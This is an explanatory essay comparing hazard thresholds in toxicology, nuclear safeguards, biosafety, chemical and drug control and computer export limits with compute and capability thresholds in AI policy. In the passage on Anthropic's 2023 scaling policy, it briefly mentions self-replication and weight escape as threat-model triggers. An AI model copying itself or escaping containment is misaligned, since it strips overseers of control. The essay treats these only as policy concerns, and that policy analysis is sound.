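# Why physical-hazard threshold methods struggle with general-purpose AI systems

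## How physical-hazard thresholds work and how AI policy borrowed them

In hazard control, a threshold is a line fixed in advance that triggers a duty, a restriction or a ban when crossed. Toxicologists set daily limits for chemicals in food and water. Nuclear inspectors count kilograms of plutonium, laboratories match their precautions to the germs they handle, and export officials require a licence once a machine exceeds a stated performance level. Since 2023, AI developers and legislators have also set thresholds for general-purpose AI. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses this term for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Familiar examples are chatbots and coding agents.

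A quantity threshold sets an amount or a count, such as milligrams, kilograms or computing operations. A risk threshold sets a probability and severity of harm, or an expected harm. A capability threshold, the form most AI companies chose, describes something an AI system can do. Physical-hazard fields developed their methods for hazards that people can weigh, culture or count, and specialists disagree about how much of those methods applies to software.

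### From a harmless dose to a permitted one

For chemicals that damage organs, the work usually starts with animals. Toxicologists give groups of rats different daily doses and compare each group with one that received none. The highest dose at which they find no statistically or biologically significant harm is the no-observed-adverse-effect level. Suppose a long-term study puts it at 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. People may be more sensitive than rats, so the toxicologists divide by 10. Some people are more sensitive than others, so they divide by 10 again:

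5 ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.05 mg per kg per day

An adult weighing 70 kg could then take in 3.5 mg a day. Each 10 is an uncertainty factor, a number toxicologists divide a tested dose by to allow for what they don't know. Together the factors produce a safety margin, a deliberate gap between the level believed dangerous and the level allowed.

*Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993), a background paper from the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes the general method. A reference dose is an estimate of the daily exposure that people, including sensitive groups, can probably have for a lifetime without appreciable risk. The paper's example starts from the same harmless dose in rats, 5 mg per kg a day. Because the hypothetical study lasted only 90 days, the assessors add a third factor of 10. Because it used an unusually large number of animals, 250 per dose, they also multiply the divisor by 0.8. The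 limit is then 5 ÷ 800, or about 0.006 mg per kg a day. Someone who takes in 0.01 mg per kg a day is below the first limit but above this one. The harmless dose in rats is the same in both cases, so the limit depends on how much the assessors know as well as on how poisonous the chemical is.

The arithmetic depends on a dose-response relation, the measured link between how much of a hazard a person receives and how much harm follows. Toxicologists also need a reason to expect that some range of doses is harmless. EPA assumed such a range for most organ damage because the body compensates, so a large number of cells may have to die before the effect shows. For substances that cause cancer, it assumed that no dose is entirely free of risk, since a few molecular events in a single cell might start a tumour.

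Specialists treat the resulting figure as approximate. The agency put its uncertainty at perhaps a factor of ten and warned against treating every dose below it as safe and every dose above it as unacceptable. The starting point also depends on the experiment. A study with few animals can miss an effect, and one with widely spaced doses can place the harmless level lower than a finer study would. Assessors can avoid part of this problem by fitting a curve to the data and starting from a modelled "benchmark dose". EPA's *GenX Tox Assessment technical factsheet March 2023 Update* (2023), which concerns a family of industrial fluorine compounds, lists this option beside the older starting points. Regulators then weigh costs, benefits and the wording of the statute, so one reference dose can lead to different legal limits in drinking water and on crops.

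### Kilograms of plutonium and the critical point

Nuclear inspectors try to detect when a state diverts civilian material to build a weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency plans this work around the "significant quantity", which the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235), and 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. How quickly inspectors need to detect a loss depends on the form of the material. The agency estimates that a state with everything else ready would need 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium metal into bomb components, and 3 to 12 months if it started with low-enriched uranium.

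The significant quantity allows for losses in manufacture, and it differs from a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”* corrects the common misreading that it is the minimum needed for a bomb. Some critics think the agency's figures are too high, though they use the same unit. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* restates a proposal to cut the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, which would bring plutonium down to roughly 1 kg.

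A criticality limit guards against accidental chain reactions in nuclear fuel. The limit applies to a ratio called k-effective, which is the number of neutrons the fuel produces divided by the number absorbed or lost through leakage. At 1.0, a chain reaction sustains itself. US reactor operators who follow the federal rule *§ 50.68 Criticality accident requirements*, published in the eCFR, must keep k-effective at or below 0.95 for racks of fresh fuel. They must calculate it as if the racks held the most reactive fuel and were flooded with water containing no boron, a neutron absorber. The result must hold with 95 per cent probability at a 95 per cent confidence level.

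For spent fuel storage, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 72.124 Criteria for nuclear criticality safety* adds the condition that an accident must not be possible unless at least two unlikely and independent changes occur. It also requires safety margins that match the uncertainty in the data and methods. Unlike toxicologists, who have to infer where harm begins, criticality engineers know that the danger point is a neutron multiplication factor of 1.0, and they are uncertain only about how close a particular rack is to it.

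### Levels, schedules and performance limits

Biosafety levels run from 1 to 4, and each is a package of practices, equipment and building features. The standard American manual is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publish with the National Institutes of Health. It is advisory, and its core principle is "protocol-driven risk assessment", because no single document can foresee every combination of risks. Laboratories choose a level by assessing both the infectious agent and the procedures staff will perform, according to *Biosafety Levels*, a page from ASPR, the preparedness office of the US health department. For example, growing a bacterium in large volumes can call for more containment than testing a patient's sample for it. An earlier edition of the CDC manual also told laboratories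 to consider the training and habits of the people doing the work.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by their danger as weapons and their use in industry. Schedule 1 holds agents such as sarin that have almost no peaceful use, and a state may keep no more than one tonne of them in total, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Schedule 3 holds chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, and a plant's owners have to declare production only if it exceeds 30 tonnes a year. The treaty defines a chemical weapon by its intended purpose, so a toxic chemical can count as one even if it isn't on any schedule.

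Export controls often use a performance limit. For example, the US government's October 2023 rule on advanced computer chips required a licence for sales to China and certain other countries if a chip's total processing performance reached 4,800. This measure combines the speed of the chip's arithmetic with the length of the numbers it handles. Officials can check the figure against a data sheet more easily than they can judge a buyer's intentions.

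Drug scheduling relies least on a numerical threshold. Under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, US officials place a drug in one of five schedules after weighing eight factors, including its potential for abuse, its pharmacology, the state of scientific knowledge and the risk of dependence. This is criteria-based review, in which officials judge each case against stated factors rather than a single limit. Potency alone does not determine the schedule. Fentanyl is far stronger than heroin, but it is in the less restrictive Schedule II because doctors use it, while heroin is in Schedule I because it has no accepted medical use in the United States.

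### The assumptions behind a threshold

Threshold methods for physical hazards work best when the hazard is a measurable quantity that stays the same between testing and use, the quantity has a known relation to harm, repeated tests give the same result, and officials can tell use from misuse.

Plutonium meets most of these conditions well. Its mass barely changes from year to year, and two competent laboratories will agree on the measurement. Toxicology meets them less well than its simple arithmetic suggests. EPA acknowledged that researchers were still debating whether "dose" should mean the amount a person swallows, the amount the body absorbs or the amount that reaches the organ. Two sound studies of the same chemical can also yield different harmless levels. Uncertainty factors can compensate for errors like these as long as the errors stay within a known multiple.

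Cheating puts the last condition to the test. IAEA inspectors expect deception, and the agency's glossary lists false records, dummy fuel assemblies and material borrowed from another site for the length of an inspection. These methods hide nuclear material without changing what it is. To detect them, inspectors use accountancy, comparing what a state declares with what they find. The removal of material from peaceful activities for weapons or for unknown purposes counts as diversion.

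Biosafety levels and drug schedules rely least on measurement. Where no common unit exists, experts judge each case, and the people who run these systems accept that two careful assessors may disagree.

### How developers build and test a general-purpose model

A language model begins with pretraining. Developers feed a neural network enormous amounts of text, and a training program adjusts the network's weights, which are its internal numbers, until it is good at predicting what comes next. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

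Later training, called post-training, turns this predictor into a usable assistant. People or automated graders score the model's answers, the training program reinforces the better ones, and developers train the model in particular skills such as programming or using software tools. A finished model can also do better when it has more computing time to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from these later techniques, although more computing power in pretraining still helps.

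Testers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, to measure what a model can do. Some researchers combine many benchmarks into a single score called a capability index. The results depend on elicitation, which covers the prompting, tools, further training and computing time that testers use to bring out an ability. A benchmark score does not show how much the model helps a person, so researchers also measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the system than without it.

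### What AI policy took over

AI policy borrowed most directly from physical-hazard regulation by writing quantity thresholds into law. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest models, applies above 10²⁶. These laws don't settle whether training compute predicts harm the way a dose does.

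In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023), the company that develops the Claude models, introduced AI safety levels "modeled loosely" on the US biosafety levels for laboratories. Level 1 covered systems that plainly could not cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chess program was one example. Level 2 covered the models of the day, which might supply weapons information missing from search engines but too unreliably to be of practical use. A model reached level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse above what search engines and textbooks already allowed. It also reached level 3 if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks designed to show early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

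Each level included containment measures, which protect the stored weights from theft or escape, and deployment measures, which govern use. Strictly, a level is the set of safeguards, as in a laboratory, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the standards as "technical and operational measures". In 2023 the company promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models' capabilities advanced faster than it could put the required safeguards in place.

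Anthropic itself pointed out that the analogy was imperfect, because the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist, while the higher AI levels covered systems nobody had built. The company left level 4 undefined until it was ready to train a level 3 model. The 2023 policy also assigned a level to a model, whose users might be doing almost anything with it, whereas a biosafety officer assigns containment to a piece of work with a particular agent. The policy borrowed the system of increasing precautions more completely than the assessment a laboratory uses to choose a level. It did keep some of that assessment, since each way of offering a level 3 model, such as a programming interface or a service for further training, had to pass expert testing.

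Safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers tie capability thresholds to safeguards, spread quickly. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one and to name the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate mitigation. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, counts 11 companies that followed Anthropic and describes the frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

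Most of these frameworks rest on capability thresholds. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective July 2026) is the ability to give people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, significant help in making or obtaining and then using chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. A risk threshold would cap the probability of the catastrophe itself. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, reports that US nuclear operators must show that the chance of damage to the reactor core stays below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and that the French limit is ten times stricter. US aviation regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of a discussion that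 the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD convened at the AI Action Summit.

A model's risk depends on its safeguards and release condition as well as its capability. The release condition is whether the model is available internally, to selected users, through a public service or as downloadable weights. A model may cross a capability threshold and still pose little risk because the developer admits few users or because safeguards stop most attempts at harm. A weaker model may pose more risk if anyone can download its weights and remove the safeguards. To infer risk from capability, an assessor has to estimate how many people would attempt the harm, how much uplift the system gives them and how often the safeguards fail.

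Participants in the summit discussion said that translation was difficult because incident data are scarce, the systems are new and their uses are broad. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people first discussed thresholds for it. That is a good reason to think numerical thresholds need not wait for a long accident record, but it does not address the breadth of uses, because reactor engineers could confine their analysis to the ways one kind of plant might fail.

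Developers favour capability thresholds largely because they and outside testers can check them with model evaluations. These checks require more judgement than reading a scale. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

AI policy borrowed thresholds but not the outside oversight that accompanies them in older industries. Behrens and Özcan found that in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk, companies must demonstrate that they meet it, and outside inspectors keep checking. AI developers mostly wrote their own thresholds and judged themselves against them. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework but lets them choose the thresholds.

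Anthropic has moved away from the biosafety model. Its 2026 recommendations for the industry keep capability thresholds as triggers, but crossing one should now prompt a demand for a strong argument that the system is safe, rather than assignment to a numbered level. British nuclear regulation works similarly. The Office for Nuclear Regulation asks each operator for a written case that it has reduced risk as far as is economically and technically feasible, and judges every site individually. Anthropic concedes that this flexibility has a drawback, since developers may differ widely on what counts as a good argument, and it would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

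### Five features of general-purpose AI

Five features of these systems strain the assumptions on which the older methods depend.

- Nobody has agreed on a dose, a unit that tracks the danger of an AI system as milligrams track the danger of a poison.
- Measured capability depends on elicitation, so two competent teams can get different answers from the same model.
- Developers replace their models within months, while many studies of harm take longer than that.
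- Some users are adversaries, who look for ways around a safeguard and try new ones when the developer closes the old.
- General-purpose AI is dual use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes, and a single system does so across whole domains such as biology and computer security.

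## The historical record: when fixed limits failed in the older fields

Regulators have faced versions of all five difficulties before. Export limits on computers are the best-documented case, because a 1997 US law required the president to justify to Congress each increase in the limits for certain countries, and congressional auditors checked the justifications.

### Export limits on computers

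In the 1990s, American firms needed a licence to sell a fast computer to countries such as China and Russia. Weapons designers, weather forecasters and car makers all used these machines. Officials set the limit in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. *Export Controls*, a September 1998 report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditor for Congress, explained that this figure indicates a machine's raw speed but not how well it runs a particular program.

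In January 1996 the US limit on computer exports to a group of 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel was 2,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones. In August 2000 President Clinton announced a single limit of 28,000 for both. In January 2002 President Bush raised it from 85,000 to 190,000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counts seven revisions since 1993 and a nearly thousandfold increase. Limits for less sensitive countries rose too. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) set one at 33,000 in March, and a second rule of the same name raised it to 45,000 in October.

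Officials set these limits by looking at the market. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) describes how they chose 28,000 MTOPS. The fastest mass-market processor in August 2000 rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. Manufacturers expected to sell a 6,100 MTOPS chip that autumn and eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 early the next year, so officials chose a figure just above that. The limit therefore reflected what companies would soon sell in bulk, and nobody had shown that machines became more dangerous at that point. A 1998 study for the Defense and Commerce departments identified 172 military applications that ran on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Of these, 47 ran on machines between the previous civilian limit of 20,000 and the new one. The president's justification discussed only 22 applications.

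Buyers could also get around the limit legally by linking many ordinary computers into a cluster. By May 1999, clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit that the president set the following year. A research centre in India, one of the restricted countries, had built its own cluster. GAO concluded that a system for controlling individual machines was ineffective.

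That verdict needs some qualification. Officials at Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, and a Defense Department analysis of October 2001 found that a cluster did not match a single high-performance machine. The market also had not always overtaken the limit by the time officials raised it. In 1998 testimony, also titled *Export Controls*, GAO said that restricted countries apparently could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. Officials justified the 2002 increase by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's new processors would be widely available early that year. They named ten manufacturers, but when GAO contacted them, only Unisys was making such a server, and some of the others had no plans to. The prediction had come from the computer industry, which had asked for the increase. GAO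 added that the higher limit would let restricted countries buy machines that they had struggled to build. So the old limit was probably still having some effect, and the history shows commercial pressure as well as technical progress.

Officials eventually abandoned MTOPS, which depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and left out how quickly a machine fetched data from memory. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), it also did not distinguish cheap clusters from the special-order machines that mattered most for national security. It could overstate a computer's scientific capability by up to a factor of two. The replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts only high-precision arithmetic. Officials multiply the peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by 0.9 for vector processors, which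 apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and by 0.3 for others. A machine without vector processors and with a peak of 2.5 trillion operations per second therefore scores 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75 weighted teraflops, which was the new limit.

In *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), GAO reported that it could not determine why officials had set the threshold at 0.75 and that the agencies had not documented how they arrived at the figure. Under that threshold, all but one of the 29 computers that the Commerce Department had licensed for export under extensive conditions since 2002 could go to countries such as China without a licence.

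The new limit did not last either. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) raised it, and the *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) raised it again. Both put into US law what members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinates export controls, had agreed. A later version of the group's shared control list sets the limit at 29 weighted teraflops, almost forty times the 2006 figure. In October 2023, the Commerce Department wrote that many people believed a single processor would soon reach 2 weighted teraflops (Federal Register, 2023), more than twice what the department had allowed for an entire computer in 2006.

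Some limits became outdated because officials neglected them. In 2006, one anti-terrorism control still covered computers that could perform 6 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) or more, roughly the speed of an Intel 386, a chip from 1985. Officials kept the limit and converted it to 0.00001 weighted teraflops.

Controls on AI chips have followed a similar course. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how chip designers responded to the first rule, of October 2022, which combined a limit on processing performance with one on the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia built chips for China that stayed under the second limit. US officials thought these could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones, so a year later they dropped the data-exchange limit and added a measure of performance per unit of chip area and a test of whether the maker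 designed or marketed the chip for data centres. Officials were also wary of giving notice, arguing in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay to the first rule would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts.

The 2023 rule still allowed Chinese companies to rent controlled chips in data centres abroad. The government closed part of that gap on 19 November 2026. Under the new rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. That equals 2,500 chips at the 2023 rule's threshold of 4,800. Officials add up the capacity of linked data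 centres, so they now count clusters, 26 years after GAO described the problem.

### Drugs that were not yet on the list

Drug schedules mostly name molecules, but a drug's effect depends on how it acts on receptors in the body. Different molecules can act on the same receptor. A chemist who alters a banned drug may therefore produce one that has a similar effect but is not on any schedule.

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) collects reports of these "new psychoactive substances" from laboratories and governments. By August 2026 it had received reports of 1,525 of them (UNODC, 2026), up from 1,396 the previous October (UNODC, 2025). Countries reported 110 for the first time in 2025 and 2026. In Europe, about one new substance a week appeared in 2025, according to Drink and Drugs News' *NPS still being detected in Europe at a rate of one a week*.

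International listing is much slower. In March 2026, the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs placed three new substances under international control (UNODC, 2026). A UNODC notice of a control decision that took effect on 25 November 2026 discusses an opioid that laboratories first reported in 2023. New substances stay on a national drug market for less than two years on average, so some disappear before they can be placed under international control.

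Governments can list a whole chemical family instead. China did this in July 2025 for the nitazenes, a group of powerful synthetic opioids. Laboratories then began to detect more orphines, a structurally different family that the listing did not cover. The most commonly reported orphine, cychlorphine, is more potent than fentanyl. By May 2026, ten countries had reported it, and laboratories had found it in 182 drug seizures and 78 fatal overdoses. Standard test strips and routine urine screens for opioids are not expected to detect it.

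UNODC regards this pattern as consistent with suppliers substituting one drug for another. But cychlorphine had been spreading since 2024, before China acted, so other causes are possible. The totals also depend on how many laboratories report and how promptly. UNODC first counted 688 substances for 2024 and warned that the figure might rise. Its *World Drug Report 2026* (2026) gives 755.

A large number of new molecules also doesn't mean that many people take them. An estimated 331 million people used drugs in 2024, according to Global Issues' *Global drug use reaches record high as increasingly potent synthetic drugs spread* (2026). About 256 million used cannabis and 25 million used cocaine, both of which governments banned long ago. The lists of banned drugs still cover what most users take, but they fail for newer, less widely used drugs, which include some of the most potent.

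Legislators have also tried to cover molecules not yet listed with analogue clauses, which extend the ban on a drug to closely related molecules.

### Pathogen names and made-to-order DNA

Lists of dangerous pathogens identify organisms and toxins by name. American law, for example, restricts who may possess "select agents", and officials review the list at least every two years. Listing by name worked reasonably well when anyone who wanted a pathogen had to obtain a sample from nature or another laboratory, because regulators could monitor laboratory freezers and shipments.

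Companies now make DNA to order from a sequence that the customer sends as a computer file. In 2002 American scientists reported that they had produced infectious poliovirus this way, without a natural sample. Companies that want to screen their orders therefore have to judge sequences, and a list of dangerous organisms is a poor guide because the danger depends on what the genetic material does. Most of a listed organism's genes don't make it dangerous, and many have close counterparts in harmless relatives, so software that flags every match will delay ordinary research. A harmful function can also come from an organism that isn't on any list.

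Function is much harder to establish than a name. In 2010 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that biologists could not reliably predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would be dangerous, and would not be able to for the foreseeable future. In 2023 the US health department widened its advice to DNA suppliers to include sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, whether or not they come from a regulated organism. The wider advice still leaves out any function that nobody has yet studied.

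There is less evidence here than for drugs. It comes from laboratory demonstrations and expert reviews, with nothing comparable to thousands of seizure reports. It shows that a list of names fits the hazard badly, but it doesn't show how much harm has followed.

### Why the nuclear limits lasted

The International Atomic Energy Agency has planned its inspections around 8 kg of plutonium since the 1970s. Over the same period, officials changed the limit for computers many times and replaced its unit. Even if the critics who want a lower nuclear figure are right, officials would need to correct it only once, because plutonium's explosive properties do not change.

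Physics also fixes the danger point for an accidental chain reaction, a k-effective of 1.0. Engineers can improve their calculations, but no new product can move that point to 0.8. In 1999 workers at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, exceeded a sound limit by putting about seven times the permitted mass of uranium into a tank, which started a chain reaction that killed two of them.

Scarcity matters as much as physics. Usable amounts of plutonium come only from reactors and the plants that process their fuel, and highly enriched uranium comes from enrichment plants. These are large, expensive sites, and inspectors can compare what goes in with what comes out. Advanced chips can also be counted, and only a few factories make them, which helps explain why governments keep trying to control them. But each generation of chips is more powerful, so the same number of chips provides more computing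 power a few years later.

Nuclear safeguards have also failed. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, much of it at sites it had never declared. The agency had been checking the material that Iraq did declare. Governments responded in 1997 with a new agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in the states that accept it. They kept the 8 kg figure because the problem was inspectors' limited access.

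### Six fields, five features

Each of the older fields shares some features with general-purpose AI. "Preparation", the nearest older equivalent of elicitation, here means anything people do to a hazard that changes how dangerous it is, such as linking computers together. The marks are judgements, with reasons given for the contested ones.

| Field | No agreed quantity | Hazard depends on preparation | Fast turnover | Adversaries | Dual use |
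|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | No | Partly: chemical form and route of exposure alter the harmful dose | Partly: manufacturers replace restricted chemicals with relatives | Partly: some producers cheat the tests | No |
| Nuclear safety and safeguards | No | Partly: shape, spacing and water alter the critical amount | No | Partly: inspectors expect cheating, but criticality engineers mainly guard against accidents | Yes |
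| Biosafety | Yes | Yes | Partly: most listed organisms are old, but laboratories can make new variants | Partly: accidents are the main concern and theft is another | Yes |
| Chemical weapons control | Partly: tonnages trigger declarations, but purpose defines a weapon | Partly: the danger of an ingredient depends on what a plant makes from it | Partly: new agents appear, but rarely | Yes | Yes |
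| Export control (computers and chips) | Partly: governments agreed on units that tracked military value poorly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drug scheduling | Partly: each drug has a measurable dose, but no unit ranks drugs by potential for abuse | Partly: purity and mixing alter the risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Toxicology has seen cases of both turnover and adversaries. Manufacturers adopted GenX, the family of fluorine compounds for which EPA set a reference dose, to replace an older chemical they were phasing out over health concerns. In 2008 Chinese milk producers added melamine, an industrial chemical, to watered-down milk. The standard test measured nitrogen as a stand-in for protein, so melamine, which is rich in nitrogen, raised the result without adding protein. About 300,000 children fell ill and at least six died.

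Chemical weapons control is rated "partly" for turnover because of the Novichok nerve agents. Attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018, when no Novichok agent was on the treaty's schedules. Member states added them in 2019, the first change to the schedules since the treaty took effect in 1997. The weapon was already illegal because the treaty's ban depends on a chemical's purpose.

Every column contains at least one "yes", so each of AI's five difficulties has a precedent, though some precedents are stronger than others. Officials in most of these fields have dealt with adversaries and dual use for decades. Only biosafety gets a full "yes" for having no agreed quantity, where the usual response has been to rely on expert judgement.

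Fixed numbers and lists have also lasted best in the two fields with the fewest "yes" marks, toxicology and nuclear safety. Six cases are too few to establish that the features caused the failures. Computers, drugs and pathogens are familiar examples because their limits ran into trouble, while limits that work attract few audits. Anyone who fills in the table already knows how each limit fared, which may influence the marks. The features also tend to occur together, so we cannot separate their effects using these cases. Nuclear material has an international inspectorate as well as physics that suits fixed limits, and we cannot know how well those limits would have lasted without the inspectors.

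"Failure" also means different things in these cases. Drug makers evaded their limits, while officials deliberately raised the limits on computers, and regular revision can be a sign that limits are well maintained. Nobody can say how much the computer controls achieved without knowing what China or Russia would have built without them.

The table only weakly supports the stronger claim that general-purpose AI is unusual in having all five features at once. No older field has five "yes" marks, but export control of computers has four and a "partly". It gets the "partly" because governments had a unit, though a poor one. AI also has a unit, training compute, which European and Californian law already use. If training compute turns out to be a poor guide to danger, AI deserves the same "partly", and the two rows are identical.

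General-purpose AI is unusual compared with plutonium or pesticides, but much less so compared with general-purpose computers. Limits on computers also became outdated quickly. The performance limit for exports to China and Russia rose nearly sevenfold between August 2000 and January 2002. In 2006 the Defense Department told GAO that it was impractical to analyse every military application of computers because of their number and diversity and the pace of change. AI developers face much the same problem when they try to list a model's possible uses.

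When US officials defended the higher limits for computers in 2000, they argued that weapons work needed more than hardware and that most of the restricted countries had little experience of it. The owner of a fast computer still had to know what to calculate. An AI system can also supply some of that knowledge, so the argument is weaker for AI to the extent that the system helps inexperienced users.

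## Measurements: whether compute, loss or a capability index can serve as a dose

In the 1990s, US officials controlled computers using a unit that was a poor measure of military value. AI policy has three candidate units: training compute, pretraining loss and a capability index.

Regulators could use compute, loss or a capability index to select models for scrutiny. A rough measure is enough for that, because experts then examine each selected model. Regulators could also use the measure to mark a level of danger, as toxicologists do with a daily limit in milligrams. For that, the measure needs a consistent relation to harm, and regulators have to be able to build a safety margin into the limit.

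### Compute lines in law

Once a general-purpose model exceeds the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can designate models below the threshold and can change the threshold.

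California's SB 53 sets a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but developers above it have to publish a safety framework only if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, introduced the figure into US policy.

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before it starts. For a standard design, the estimate is 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens, the words and word fragments into which software cuts the training text. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights in its largest version, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

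6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That puts the model above the European line and below the Californian one.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made a detailed case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Developers know the compute figure early, but they can test for dangerous abilities only once a model exists. Outsiders can check the figure against hardware records. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold exempts most small developers. Heim and Koessler nevertheless saw compute as a first filter. They wanted regulators to use it to decide which developers must notify them and test their models, and then to choose safeguards based on the test results.

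Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models have repeatedly overtaken larger ones because better data and training methods also improve performance. In December 2024, for example, Meta released a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.3 that performed about as well, on the benchmarks Meta chose to publish, as its 405-billion-weight model from five months earlier. If Meta used 15 trillion tokens, pretraining the smaller model took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about a sixth of the larger model's total and below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

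A filter can tolerate some misses like this one. The example is a bigger problem for the claim that a developer can reduce its compute only by building a weaker model. A model's compute total also depends on what regulators count. The AI Act's preamble includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, while SB 53 lists fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. When a small model is trained on a large model's answers, neither law clearly adds the large model's training compute to the small model's total.

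### Most Claude models of 2026 fall below California's line

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier of capability, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many had used far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's disclosures, points out that outsiders had overestimated the figures. Compute can be checked in principle, but this information was not public until McCandlish posted it.

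According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish later clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning and other post-training. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the same discussion that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to exceed 10²⁶. Under SB 53, a company that has trained a model above that line must publish a report with each new model above it, but not with models below it. The law therefore applies to Anthropic only if at least one of its models exceeds 10²⁶, and even then most of its 2026 releases would not require a report.

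Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the low totals the same day in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to 机器之心, he argues that better training methods have contributed so much to recent progress that total training compute is now a much worse indicator of a model's ability than pretraining loss. He thinks a developer might one day stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP. Compute would still be perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it, but a limit on single runs would miss much of this use.

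Since June 2026 Anthropic has called for a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers, which David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that in October he asked on X whether 10²⁵ was still the frontier and warned that a bill written by Anthropic would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. On 30 November he added that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

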